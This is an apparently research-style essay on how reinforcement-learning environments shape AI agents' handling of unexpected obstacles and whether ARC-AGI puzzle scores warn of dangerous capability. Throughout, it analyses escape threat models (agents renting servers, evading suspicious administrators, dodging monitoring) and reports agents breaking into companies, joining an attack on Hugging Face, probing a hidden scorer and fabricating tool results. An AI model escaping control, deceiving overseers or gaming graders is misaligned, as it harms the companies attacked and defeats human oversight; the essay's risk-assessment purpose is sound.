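Training probably explains much of why METR found the agents of early 2026 better at software projects than at stealth or predicting an opponent. Developers train models on huge numbers of tasks that a computer can grade, and few of those tasks seem to include anyone trying to catch the agent. But if the training is broad enough, an escaped agent might meet very little that is new to it.

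### Learning from whatever works

In agentic reinforcement learning, an environment is a computer system in which a model can act, such as a copy of a holiday-rental website with made-up listings. A task consists of an instruction ("find the cheapest two-bedroom flat for these dates") and a grader, usually a program that checks the result. For the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain questioned 18 people who build or use such environments. They found that developers had started with mathematics and programming and were moving into office work, such as filing expense reports. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000 to create. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) explain in a survey of such environments that developers mostly use simulations because real-world practice is expensive, risky and impossible to repeat exactly.

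The model attempts each task several times, and the attempts differ because it chooses its words partly at random. Training then makes the actions in the better attempts more likely. In a common method called GRPO, attempt $i$ gets the weight

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the average and the standard deviation of the rewards in its group.

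Suppose an agent tries eight times to set up a program on a machine whose installer is broken. Six attempts fail, and two succeed by fetching the program from somewhere else. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each success a weight of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training then makes everything the agent did in the two successful attempts a little more likely, including the detour around the installer. It also makes any pointless or improper steps in those attempts more likely, because the grader checks only the result.

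If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing. Barber and Denain's interviewees therefore wanted tasks that the model passes at least 2–3% of the time, and one suggested discarding a task once the rate reaches about 70%. Before training, *SWE-Universe* (2026) removed programming tasks that were too easy or too hard. It allowed the agent up to 200 turns per attempt.

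An agent learns most from obstacles that some of its attempts get past. It learns nothing from an obstacle that is impossible to get past, not even to stop and report it, unless the developer rewards stopping. This may be partly why agents kept looking for a way around when their tasks were impossible.

### Where the obstacles come from

Many obstacles in training are accidental. One researcher complained to Barber and Denain that everyone's approach to copying websites is to "vibe code a buggy website which isn't useful". *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a training run in which the developers made 305 fixes across 114 collections of environments. They had checked the environments beforehand, but found many of the faults only when increasingly capable agents tried to earn rewards in them. One public collection contained tasks with empty instructions, and another lacked programs that 982 of its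 tasks needed. In a third, SWE-Gym, agents could find the official solution in the project's history.

Test sets are usually checked more carefully than training data, but they have similar faults. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports repairing or removing 480 of the 731 tasks in a programming benchmark. Some of the benchmark's tests tried to read files that nobody had created.

*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of SWE-Gym, in which 55% of the 2,001 tasks judged had a test that rejected correct solutions. A typical faulty test relied on a detail the instructions never mentioned. Such tests appeared in 74% of the tasks that a small model never solved and 20% of those it sometimes solved. The unsolved tasks did little harm because they gave the model nothing to learn from. But the faulty tasks it sometimes solved supplied about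 a fifth of the groups it learned from, and in those a correct solution earned a reward only if it also matched the hidden test.

A model trained this way gets some practice guessing what an unseen checker will accept. That might help explain why OpenAI's agents thought so much about their scorer in July, although OpenAI's tasks may be cleaner than SWE-Gym's.

An agent's own mistakes are another source of obstacles. A model that learns by imitating successful attempts rarely sees the problems its own errors cause. In reinforcement learning, as *SENTINEL* (2026) points out, a model learns from the situations its own actions lead to. For example, an agent that deletes the wrong folder has to finish the task without it.

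Developers also add faults on purpose. *Controllable and Verifiable Tool-Use Data Synthesis for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training with useless extra tools and noisy results. *Bench2Robust* (2026) makes tools fail so that the model has to retry, switch tools, or recognise that no route remains. *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026) adds a message explaining the error to each failed attempt and has the model continue from there as further training. After this training, a model with 8 billion parameters recovered from errors 5.7 percentage points more often, and its overall accuracy rose from 42.75% to 46.75%.

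This practice teaches agents to read the error message, try again and look for another approach, but they still don't do so reliably. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) cites a test with timeouts, missing tools and changed data formats. In up to 22.2% of trials, agents called the same tool three or more times in a row. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) adds that after a failure, some agents drift from the goal or invent the result they could not get.

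Some practitioners doubt that accidental faults teach anything useful. Auriel, in *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)*, warns vendors that broken environments make models worse. Zhang and colleagues found support for this when they trained some models on audited tasks and others on the original ones, with the same number and difficulty of tasks. The models trained on audited tasks scored 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on two programming benchmarks. But the benchmarks measured software repair, so they don't show whether faulty tasks also make a model more persistent or more willing to cheat.

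### Two ways for training to help

Training might prepare an agent for real obstacles by giving it practice on the same kinds, such as a locked account or a missing package. It might also teach the agent ways of handling obstacles it has never met. If it does only the first, the agent should do badly on obstacles unlike those it practised on.

OpenAI tested something close to this on a robot hand. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) trained a program entirely in simulation to turn the faces of a cube. Ordinary software chose the turns, so the program only had to handle the cube. Because the simulation could not match the real hand exactly, the researchers varied its properties at random, starting with a single version and automatically widening the range as the program improved.

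On an earlier task, turning a block, widening the ranges automatically worked far better on the real hand than having people set them. After the same amount of training, both programs managed over 40 turns in simulation, out of a possible 50. On the real hand, the program trained with automatically widened ranges averaged 13.3 turns and the other averaged 2.7. The best program for the cube later completed a sequence as long as the hardest cube solution in two of ten trials, and half of it in six. Those trials used sensors inside the cube, and the program never completed the full sequence with cameras alone.

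The researchers then put a rubber glove on the hand, tied some of its fingers together, covered it with a blanket, and poked the cube with a pen and a toy giraffe. The program had not encountered any of these conditions in training, but it could still turn the cube several times under each one. It had practiced with a wide enough range of unusual hands to be able to use a gloved one. The program also had a memory, and its first few moves in each trial were slower than the later ones, which Akkaya and colleagues took as a sign that it was learning how the particular hand and cube behaved.

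To widen the range of tasks, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) at DeepMind trained agents in XLand, a 3D world where software generated the landscapes, objects and goals, and picked new tasks to suit each agent's progress. After playing about 700,000 different games, the final agent scored at least some points in every test task that a person could solve, including capture the flag, which it had never played.

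In one test, the agent had to reach a purple pyramid on a higher floor with no ramp leading up to it, a situation that could not occur in training. It walked around, then began throwing objects. After about five seconds, a slab landed leaning against the upper floor. The agent used a gadget to freeze the slab in place and walked up it. Stooke and colleagues were unsure why the agent threw the objects. It may have been looking for a hidden ramp, or it may have had a general habit of moving things around when it did not know what to do.

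If the agent was experimenting at random out of habit, it solved a new problem with a practised skill. Trying things at random and noticing when something useful happens is a crude method, but it works on many problems nobody has trained for. It works much better in a two-minute game, where a badly thrown slab does no harm, than on a server whose owner reads the logs and could notice failed attempts. XLand's tasks also had a lot in common, since the controls and physics never changed.

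### How far do language models carry their training?

Language models start out knowing far more, and the results of training them further are mixed. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained two small models in one of five environments at a time and tested them in all five: an online shop, a search engine, a crafting game, a simulated household and a simple grid world. Scores rose by 15 to 79 points in the environment the model had trained in. In the other four, they rose by an average of 3.3 points for one model and 3.4 for the other.

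Results varied widely around the averages. Training on the search engine raised the larger model's score in the shop from 28.6 to 47.1, because it had learned to pick out and search for the important details. Training in the grid world cut its score in the shop from 28.6 to 10.3. The grid world lists the possible actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the model came to depend on the list. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) also found large gains in the training environment and frequent losses elsewhere.

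Other experiments found more transfer. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026) trained a model on simulated customer support and tested it on tasks such as managing servers and grading coursework, involving 604 tools in total. Its success rate rose from 18.8% to 25.6%. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trained a model to predict how a computer system would respond to an agent's actions, using only command-line sessions. Its score rose by 14.2 points on command-line sessions, 11.5 on software projects and 11.8 on web search. Predicting a response is easier than knowing what to do about it, but an agent that predicts responses correctly will notice sooner when something is wrong.

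How developers train a model also affects what carries over. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) describes training a model over repeated attempts, so that exploring in an early attempt could help in a later one. On two kinds of household task that it had not practised, the model succeeded 81.0% and 50.2% of the time, compared with 58.1% and 36.0% after ordinary reinforcement learning. Although these tasks closely resembled the ones it had practised, the gap suggests that developers can train exploration as a skill in its own right.

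The cleanest test of what kind of novelty a model can handle comes from *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025). A model with 4 billion parameters learned to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. Sun and colleagues then changed the problems in three ways, which happen to match the first three kinds of obstacle in the server-renting example:

| Change to the problem | Success after training | Similar obstacle when renting a server |
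| --- | --- | --- |
| Harder versions of practised problems | 50–75% when slightly harder, under 10% when much harder | A rejected card |
| Two practised skills in one problem, such as a moving box with gravity | 60–70%, from almost nothing before training | Hiring a person to pass an identity check |
| A new kind of motion that needs a different approach, such as a ball that repeats its path exactly | Close to 0% | A check that resembles no earlier one |

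Sun and colleagues suspect that the combinations went well because a programmer can join two pieces of simulation code without needing a new idea. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) found a similar result with number puzzles, where models reused partial solutions in new arrangements but kept failing on some shapes. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found little transfer to harder problems that needed a skill the model had never practised.

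Training can, however, teach a model to solve a kind of problem that was new to it. Sun and colleagues also invented a programming language for an old factory game. The same 4-billion-parameter model failed every problem of one type, even with 128 attempts at each. Ordinary pass-or-fail training did not help, because there were no successes to learn from. So the researchers first gave partial credit for each test a program passed, then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 rounds of training, the model still solved fewer than 1% of the problems. Its success rate then rose sharply to nearly 100%. The method did not work on a harder type of problem from the same game.

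So developers can train a model to solve at least some unfamiliar problems if they can build a training environment that rewards partial progress. Without such training, a model seems much better at combining familiar skills than at coming up with new ideas. But the models in Xi's and Sun's experiments had 3 to 7 billion parameters. The leading models are much larger and train on a far wider mix of tasks, so they probably face fewer problems that need a new idea.

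### How much is left unseen?

A rule from codebreaking gives a rough way to estimate how often an agent would meet something new. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed it during the Second World War while working on German ciphers. If a collection contains $N$ cases and $N_1$ types that occur exactly once, then

$$P(\text{the next case is of a new type}) \approx \frac{N_1}{N}$$

This is because, if all the cases are shuffled, the last one is of a new type only if no other case shares its type. Each case is equally likely to come last, so the chance that the last one is of a new type is the share of cases whose type occurs once. The next case should be about as likely to be of a new type. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) applies the same rule to facts in a language model's training data.

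Suppose that developers could sort every obstacle their agents met in training, and found a million cases with 20,000 types that occurred only once. The chance that the next obstacle is of a new type would be 2%. An agent whose escape involves 50 obstacles would meet at least one new type with a probability of

$$1-0.98^{50} \approx 64\%$$

With ten obstacles it would be about 18%, so a short escape could easily involve nothing new.

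A new type of obstacle will not necessarily stop the agent. If the agent gets past 70% of new types, the chance that one of them stops it in the 50 is about 26%. If it gets past 20%, the chance is about 55%.

Nobody has published such a count, and the result would depend on how types are defined. If a card rejected by one hosting company and a card rejected by another were different types, almost every obstacle would be new. The rule also ignores what the model has read. The model may know a great deal about an obstacle that never came up in its practice, which would make 2% too high. A bigger problem is that the rule assumes the next case comes from the same source as the earlier ones. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) states this assumption formally as independent samples from one unknown distribution. Simulated websites are not a random sample of real ones, so the true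 figure could be much higher even without an opponent.

An adaptive opponent, such as an administrator who suspects that a customer is an AI, violates the assumption because she deliberately picks unfamiliar responses. She might phone to ask about something that happened on the account last month. Suppose that 45 of the 50 obstacles are ordinary, each with a 2% chance of being new, and that the opponent chooses the other five, each with a 50% chance of being new. The chance of at least one new type is then $1-0.98^{45}\times0.5^{5}$, or about 99%.

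She doesn't need to know what was in the training data either. If a question confuses the agent, she can ask more like it. If she only follows the usual procedure, the ordinary estimate is more accurate.

### What the practice leaves out

Reinforcement learning is poorly suited to teaching an agent about people who react slowly. If an administrator grows suspicious over three weeks, one attempt has to last three weeks or simulate them. Barber and Denain's interviewees still described long tasks as a future direction. GRPO, in its basic form, also gives every action in an attempt the same weight. When an agent fails after thousands of actions because somebody became suspicious on the second day, the reward doesn't show which action caused the failure.

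Li and colleagues found existing environments poorly suited to situations with several agents. They also found that researchers have good ways of checking whether an environment works correctly, but have done much less to check whether it resembles reality. A developer could therefore train an agent against simulated administrators for months without knowing whether real administrators behave the same way.

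An agent gets little practice with rare obstacles. If an obstacle appears in one attempt in 100,000, and the agent gets past it one time in 50, it will succeed about once in five million attempts. Sun and colleagues make a similar point about hard problems in large mixed collections, where the model seldom meets any particular problem often enough to learn it.

Mistakes in training also have few lasting consequences, because developers can reset the environment after each attempt. Suppose one approach succeeds three times in eight and wrecks the machine the other five times, while a more careful one succeeds twice in eight and never does damage. A pass-or-fail grader would score the first higher. If the agent wrecked a stolen server, it would lose a copy of itself and probably alert the owner.

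Developers could fill some of these gaps by using models to play the other people in a simulation. XLand's later agents already practised against increasingly strong opponents. Developers also have commercial reasons to train agents that can negotiate or test a company's defences. If such training becomes common and realistic, fewer of an administrator's responses will be new to an agent.

### Does each field need its own data?

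The LessWrong author who called weak fluid intelligence good news for safety also described a possible future in which models stay "hungry for domain data" and improve mainly in fields where their developers have plenty of relevant data or can generate it. The author cites an Epoch AI estimate that general-purpose text may run out between 2026 and 2032, and companies would then have to choose which fields to pay for. Models would improve fastest in fields that a computer can simulate or grade, so they would get better at hacking faster than at keeping up a false identity among suspicious colleagues.

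The opposing view is that practice in many fields improves general skills, which help everywhere. The LessWrong author accepts that this is happening to some extent, because models are improving gradually in many areas at once.

Developers' purchases are some evidence of what they believe about how far skills transfer. Barber and Denain mention a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, and a figure of around $300,000 for a good copy of a complex product such as Slack. That would be a strange use of money if general skills were enough, although a developer who wanted general skills would also buy as much variety as possible. One of their interviewees said that mathematics tasks are easy to create but do not carry over as well to other abilities, which fits better with the view that models need training on particular kinds of tasks. A proper test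 would compare a new model's gains in fields its developers had bought environments for with its gains elsewhere, but companies keep their lists of purchases private.

A commenter under the LessWrong post took a position in between, suggesting that varied practice teaches a model, among other things, habits of exploring and learning from what it finds, and that these can become practised skills like any other. The experiments fit this fairly well. Improvements in searching carried over from a search engine to an online shop, because both return a list of results for a query. Most software also reports errors, so habits from one program should help with the next. The same habits may not help much with people who are hiding what they know.

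If each field needs its own data, that would slow AI down less than it seems, because models can help produce the data. The LessWrong author expects companies to first build an AI that is good at AI research, then have it create practice material for other fields. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes an early form of this, in which agents turn existing software into new tasks, with tests to grade the solutions. This works well for programming because a computer can run the tests. Practice at deceiving an administrator would be much harder to generate, since the grader would have to know what a real administrator would notice.

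## Do scores on abstraction puzzles track dangerous capability?

Training leaves gaps, and testing models on unfamiliar problems seems a natural way to track whether those gaps are closing. If weak adaptability keeps an AI under control, low scores should be reassuring and rising scores should be a warning. The best-known such tests are the ARC-AGI puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded. During 2026, the leading models' scores on the newest version rose from almost zero to perfect. AI agents broke into real companies that same year, so we can check how useful the scores were as a warning.

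### From coloured grids to games without instructions

ARC-AGI-1, which Chollet published in 2019, consists of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after some change, followed by a new grid. The solver has to work out the rule and draw the result exactly. Language models receive the colours as numbers. Here is an invented puzzle, easier than most real ones, in which 0 is the black background. The first example is

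$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0&0&0\\0&5&5&0\\0&5&0&0\\0&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}\to\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0&0\\0&2&2&0\\0&2&0&0\\0&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

and the second is

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0&3\\0&0&0&0\\5&5&5&0\\0&5&0&0\end{pmatrix}\to\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0\\3&3&3&0\\0&3&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

What happens to this grid?

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&0&5&0\\0&0&5&5\\0&0&0&0\\4&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The first example fits several rules. Grey shapes (5) might always turn red (2), or they might take the colour of the top-left cell. The second example rules out both. "Take the colour of the odd cell in the top row" still fits, but it fails on the new grid, where the top row contains only part of the shape. The rule that works throughout is that the grey shape takes the colour of the single odd cell, which then disappears. So the shape turns yellow (4) and the bottom-left cell turns black. The next puzzle has a different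 rule, so remembering this one helps little.

ARC-AGI-2 (2025) kept the format and made the puzzles harder for machines. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports a study in which people with no training could solve all of them. The best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24%.

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small video games that come without instructions. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes one called cd82. The player has a container, some paint and a target pattern in the top-left corner. One button turns the container and another dips it in the paint, but the buttons have no labels, and the player isn't told that the goal is to reproduce the pattern. By pressing buttons and watching, the player can learn that the container's position determines which side gets painted, so the solution is to turn it before dipping it. Later levels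 add complications, so the player has to remember what worked and understand why.

The score depends on how many actions the player needs. Under the rule published at launch, a completed level earns

$$\left(\min\left(1,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)\right)^2$$

where $h$ is a human baseline and $a$ is the number of actions the AI took. An AI that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that needs three times as many gets 11%. People don't get 100% on average either. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

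### The record in 2026

To be useful as a warning, a score should rise before models become dangerous and stay low for systems that aren't dangerous. It also shouldn't change much when testers alter a detail of the test unrelated to the danger.

The table combines figures from ARC Prize's *Results* page, ARC Prize's separate tests of different harnesses, and OpenAI's test of GPT-5.6. The ARC-AGI-3 figures for GPT-5.6 are for the Sol model, and those for GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 are for Astra.

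| Model | Listed | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, shared harness | ARC-AGI-3, developer's memory settings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | Spring | 85% | 0.43% | – |
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July | 92.5% | 7.8% | 38.3% (public games only) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 90.4% | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 | 2 September | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October | 91.3% | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 93.8% | 81.2% | 97.7% |
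| GPT-6.2 | 17 November | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 scored 85% on one ARC test and less than half a percent on the next. Anyone using the puzzles to judge how dangerous it is would have had to decide which score to rely on, and could not have decided that from the scores alone.

The foundation replaces each version when models get good at it, because it wants to measure what people can still do that AI can't. This is sensible for a research benchmark, but it means that models score near zero on each new version, however capable they already are. When ARC-AGI-3 came out, every leading model scored below 1%, and The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that its creators took this to show how far AI was from human-like adaptability. This will probably happen again soon. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the foundation, in its results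 of 4 December, announced ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas. A low score on that version will not mean that a model has become safer.

### How much do the test settings matter?

ARC Prize tests every model in the same simple harness to make the comparison fair. In July, OpenAI looked at how the harness worked because it was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved long-standing problems in mathematics, did so badly at simple games.

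OpenAI found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans or guesses behind them, so it had to work out the game afresh on every turn. Once the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI changed both settings to match its own products, which keep the reasoning and summarise old material instead of deleting it (called compaction). On the 25 public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

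The official 7.8% comes from a different set of games, which ARC Prize does not publish, so the fair comparison is with 13.3%. Even from that higher baseline, two memory settings nearly tripled the same model's score.

Other harnesses raised the score further. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened, and plan with it. Sol reached 95.35%. This score is somewhat inflated, because they reran any game where it scored below 80 with more reasoning and kept the better result. NVIDIA (2026) used a harness it had first built for optimising software to raise Claude Opus 5's score on the public games from about 30% to 100%. The model completed all 183 levels.

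In July 2026, Sol scored 7.8%, 13.3%, 38.3% or 95.35% with the same weights, depending on the games and the harness.

GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on memory. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it scored 62.7% with the shared harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep, and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves its reasoning. At a "low" reasoning setting, the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient in their actions even after AI could finish the games.

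The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports Chollet's view of which settings are fair. He rules out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepts general-purpose settings that any customer can use and that weren't designed with ARC-AGI-3 in mind. He admits that letting each company use different settings makes comparisons less equal, but thinks this is acceptable if the settings and costs are reported. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score.

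A shared harness is the wrong choice for judging escape risk. An agent on a stolen server would use the best harness it could find or write, and would have no reason to discard its own reasoning after every step. The relevant score is the highest anyone can get from the model, including with the specialised harnesses that Chollet excludes. By that standard, Sol was already very good at these games in July. But outside teams produced the high scores, no earlier than around the time of the attack on Hugging Face, and the official score was still 7.8%.

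### What were the earlier models getting wrong?

Before OpenAI's discovery, ARC Prize had reviewed 160 recordings of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 playing the games. It used AI coding assistants to compare the models' reasoning with a correct strategy for each game, and people checked the findings. The models failed in three main ways.

Most often, the models identified what a button did but not what it was for. In cd82, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth step that one button turned the container, and by its sixth that another applied paint, but it never combined these into a plan. The models also mistook games for ones they knew. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as Breakout, in which a player knocks out bricks with a ball, and spent its actions testing rules that did not apply. Models sometimes beat a level for the wrong reason. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in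 37 actions using the mistaken theory that a click teleported its character. It kept that theory on the second level, which needed the real rule, and never recovered.

Opus tended to settle quickly on a theory and act on it even when it was wrong. GPT-5.5 was more likely to mention the right idea, but it kept considering others and didn't build a plan on any of them.

The harness may have caused some of this. A model that loses its reasoning after each action would probably drift between theories, as GPT-5.5 did. Opus's wrong theories are harder to explain that way, because it remembered them and failed the level by trusting them. They also resemble the same model's mistake in Anthropic's security test, where it wrongly assumed that a real company had agreed to take part, and the company lost its users' data as a result.

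ARC Prize argues that its games make the same demands as real tasks, because agents will meet unfamiliar websites, forms and internal tools that nobody described to them in advance. Agents will meet such things, but a hosting company's order form, for example, is full of familiar words and conventions that the games deliberately leave out. A model that fails without these clues can still be quite capable when it has them.

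### Would a low score have cleared a dangerous model?

Suppose a developer had decided in early 2026 to treat any model scoring below 10% on ARC-AGI-3 as too unadaptable to cause serious trouble. All four of these models would have passed:

| Model | Official ARC-AGI-3 score | What it did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Below 1% | Installed a working copy of another model on a hacked server in 29 of 36 test runs |
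| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | Broke into a real company during a security test |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | Completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company in 3 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Joined the attack on Hugging Face |

ARC Prize lists Sol's score under 9 July, two days before agents first got into Hugging Face's servers. Lowering the threshold would not have helped much. A threshold of 5% would have caught Sol but not the other three, and any threshold low enough to catch Opus 4.7 would have flagged nearly every model.

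A low score can hide dangerous capability partly because ARC's scoring rule penalizes extra actions. Claude Mythos 5 took about 1,300 actions after deciding on its plan to publish a malicious software package. If a skilled person could have done it in 50, the model would score $(50/1300)^2$, or about 0.15%, under ARC's formula. The package still reached fifteen computers. An inefficient agent can do damage where extra attempts have little downside and nobody is tracking them.

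There is a more basic problem. A score is useful as a warning only to the extent that dangerous and harmless models score differently. For a low score, the relevant number is

$$\frac{P(\text{low score}\mid \text{dangerous})}{P(\text{low score}\mid \text{not dangerous})}$$

A low score is reassuring if dangerous models are much less likely than harmless ones to get it. Until late July, though, no model had officially scored above 8%, so dangerous and harmless models were about equally likely to score low, and a low score gave no information about whether a model was dangerous.

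The scores did rise sharply in September, after the break-ins. ARC-AGI-2 scores fit the timing better, because leading models had already reached 85–92% by July. But they had risen along with practically every other measure of AI ability, so it is hard to say what they added to those measures.

### Would a high score have flagged a harmless one?

In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde describes a small network that solved 44% of the public ARC-AGI-1 test after an hour and a half of training from scratch on one gaming graphics card. GPT-4o, a leading general model in 2024, scored about 5% on that benchmark. Vakde's network was trained only on coloured grids and can't read text.

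In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a program that scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles without a neural network. It searches for short rules that reproduce the examples, and costs far less than a cent per puzzle. It scored about as well as the third-best competition entry of 2025, though the organisers tested that entry on hidden puzzles.

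By December 2026 such systems had nearly caught up with the best general models on the older puzzles. Yi-Chia Chen won the 2026 competition on ARC-AGI-2 with 91.25%, while GPT-5.6 had scored 92.5% in July. In the separate ARC-AGI-3 competition, according to Faisal, a team called Tufa Labs reached 72.56%. That is higher than GPT-6 Astra's score in the shared harness, although the games may have been different. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes competition systems as purpose-built methods that run under strict computing limits. As entered, they take in a grid and return a grid or a move, so they could not open an email account or keep a hacking campaign going for five days.

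A defender of the indicator could fairly ignore these systems and look only at general models, because nobody proposes to judge a puzzle solver's danger by its puzzle score. That would avoid the most obvious false alarms, but developers could still raise a general model's score by training it for the test. Google's Gemini 3 had evidently seen a good deal of ARC material, since it knew the colour code without being told. If a developer trains a general model on thousands of similar games, its score will go up, but the increase won't show whether the model has also become better at dealing with a suspicious administrator, which is the kind of ability the score was supposed to measure.

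### How strong is this evidence?

The table of low scorers has only four models, and they did quite different things. Two of the entries describe prepared tests with easy targets. The incidents also depended on opportunity. Opus 4.7 reached a real company because Anthropic had mistakenly connected a test to the internet, and other models might have done the same if given the chance.

The Hugging Face case is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the unreleased research model did most of the work and ARC Prize's table has no score for it. That model was similar in scale to Sol, so a score near Sol's would not be surprising, but it could have been much higher. The table also omits Claude Mythos 5, which met and got past the most obstacles in Anthropic's tests.

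Danger also depends on what a model is inclined to do, which abstraction puzzles don't measure. OpenAI drastically changed its agents' inclinations just by running them with the instructions and harness of its public products.

### What can be said for the puzzles?

Chollet claimed less for ARC than some of its admirers do. In a comment from January 2025 that Willison quotes, he wrote that failing the test showed a near-total inability to adapt, while passing it showed "non-zero fluid intelligence" but gave little indication of how intelligent the system was. On this view, the test can detect whether a system has any fluid intelligence, but its scores should not be read as a measure of how much.

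Scores on ARC-AGI-1 did give one early warning. Leading models took four years to get from 0% to 5%, and then in December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computing power. Chollet called this a "step-function increase" and said that people would have to revise their intuitions about what AI could do (quoted in Willison, 2024). ARC Prize (2025) says the benchmark pinpointed when reasoning systems arrived, meaning models that think at length before they answer. The agents of 2026 descend from those systems, so the warning came about a year and a half before the attack on Hugging Face.

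This is the best argument for using the puzzles as an early warning, and it deserves some weight. But o3 had trained on the public ARC puzzles, and its results in mathematics and programming jumped at the same time, so people would have noticed the advance without ARC. ARC Prize had already concluded that brute-force methods could solve many ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, which therefore carried little information about general intelligence. And a warning that applies to a whole generation of models doesn't help identify which of them to worry about.

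The puzzles might instead measure one of the abilities that would make an AI dangerous. In July, OpenAI's agents were good at hacking but bad at working out why their computers kept resetting and how the hidden scorer judged them. Those two problems look a lot like ARC-AGI-3 games, because both involved an unexplained mechanism, little feedback and nobody to ask. Eight weeks later, the ARC-AGI-3 score in the shared harness had risen from 7.8% to 62.7%. If the games measure what they seem to, agents built on GPT-6 Astra should do much better at problems like those two. ARC Prize's account of how Astra plays makes this plausible. Astra wrote down each game's rules in its own compact notation and, when allowed to run code, built tools that checked its predictions against what it saw. For one maze with guards, it wrote a separate program to predict the guards' patrols.

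Nobody seems to have tested the prediction, and there are reasons to expect a smaller improvement than the scores suggest. In a game, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and the rules don't change because the player has worked them out. The guards in the maze follow a program, and the games don't test whether an AI can handle an administrator who hides what she knows. ARC Prize says that the games don't represent the complexity of the real world and that a perfect score doesn't prove general intelligence.

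A high score is therefore a reason to look harder at what a model can do against people, especially if the model got it without special training, but a low score doesn't justify less scrutiny.

### What do developers' safety frameworks measure?

The leading developers' policies tie safeguards to what a model can do, and they generally don't use abstraction scores. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to speed up its own development. A model counts as "High" in cybersecurity if, for example, it could automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Google DeepMind's framework sets similar "critical capability levels" for areas such as weapons, hacking and AI research.

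These policies are based on whether a model can do a harmful thing, by improvising or by habit, which avoids most of the trouble with the puzzles. A model that breaks into servers using only familiar tricks would still count as dangerous. The warning also came in time, since OpenAI first treated a model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, five months before the attack on Hugging Face. The rating was right about the danger, but OpenAI's usual filters were off during the July exercises.

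Tests of dangerous capability have weaknesses too. Their results also depend on the harness, which is why Pan and colleagues accused Google DeepMind and OpenAI of underestimating their models' ability to replicate. Testers also have to think of the harmful task in advance. A framework that tracks weapons, hacking and AI research could miss a model that gets its way mainly by misleading its supervisors. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework begins to address this with levels for "instrumental reasoning", based on whether a model understands its own situation well enough, and is stealthy enough, to get around basic monitoring. That is close to the ability METR found weakest in the agents of early 2026, and coloured-grid puzzles can't test it because they include no monitoring to get around.

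## How can adaptability to unanticipated obstacles be measured in realistic settings?

Several research groups have built more realistic tests than the ARC puzzles, usually by giving an agent an ordinary task and then making part of it go wrong. The results depend heavily on what goes wrong and how much warning the agent gets.

### Changing the world mid-task

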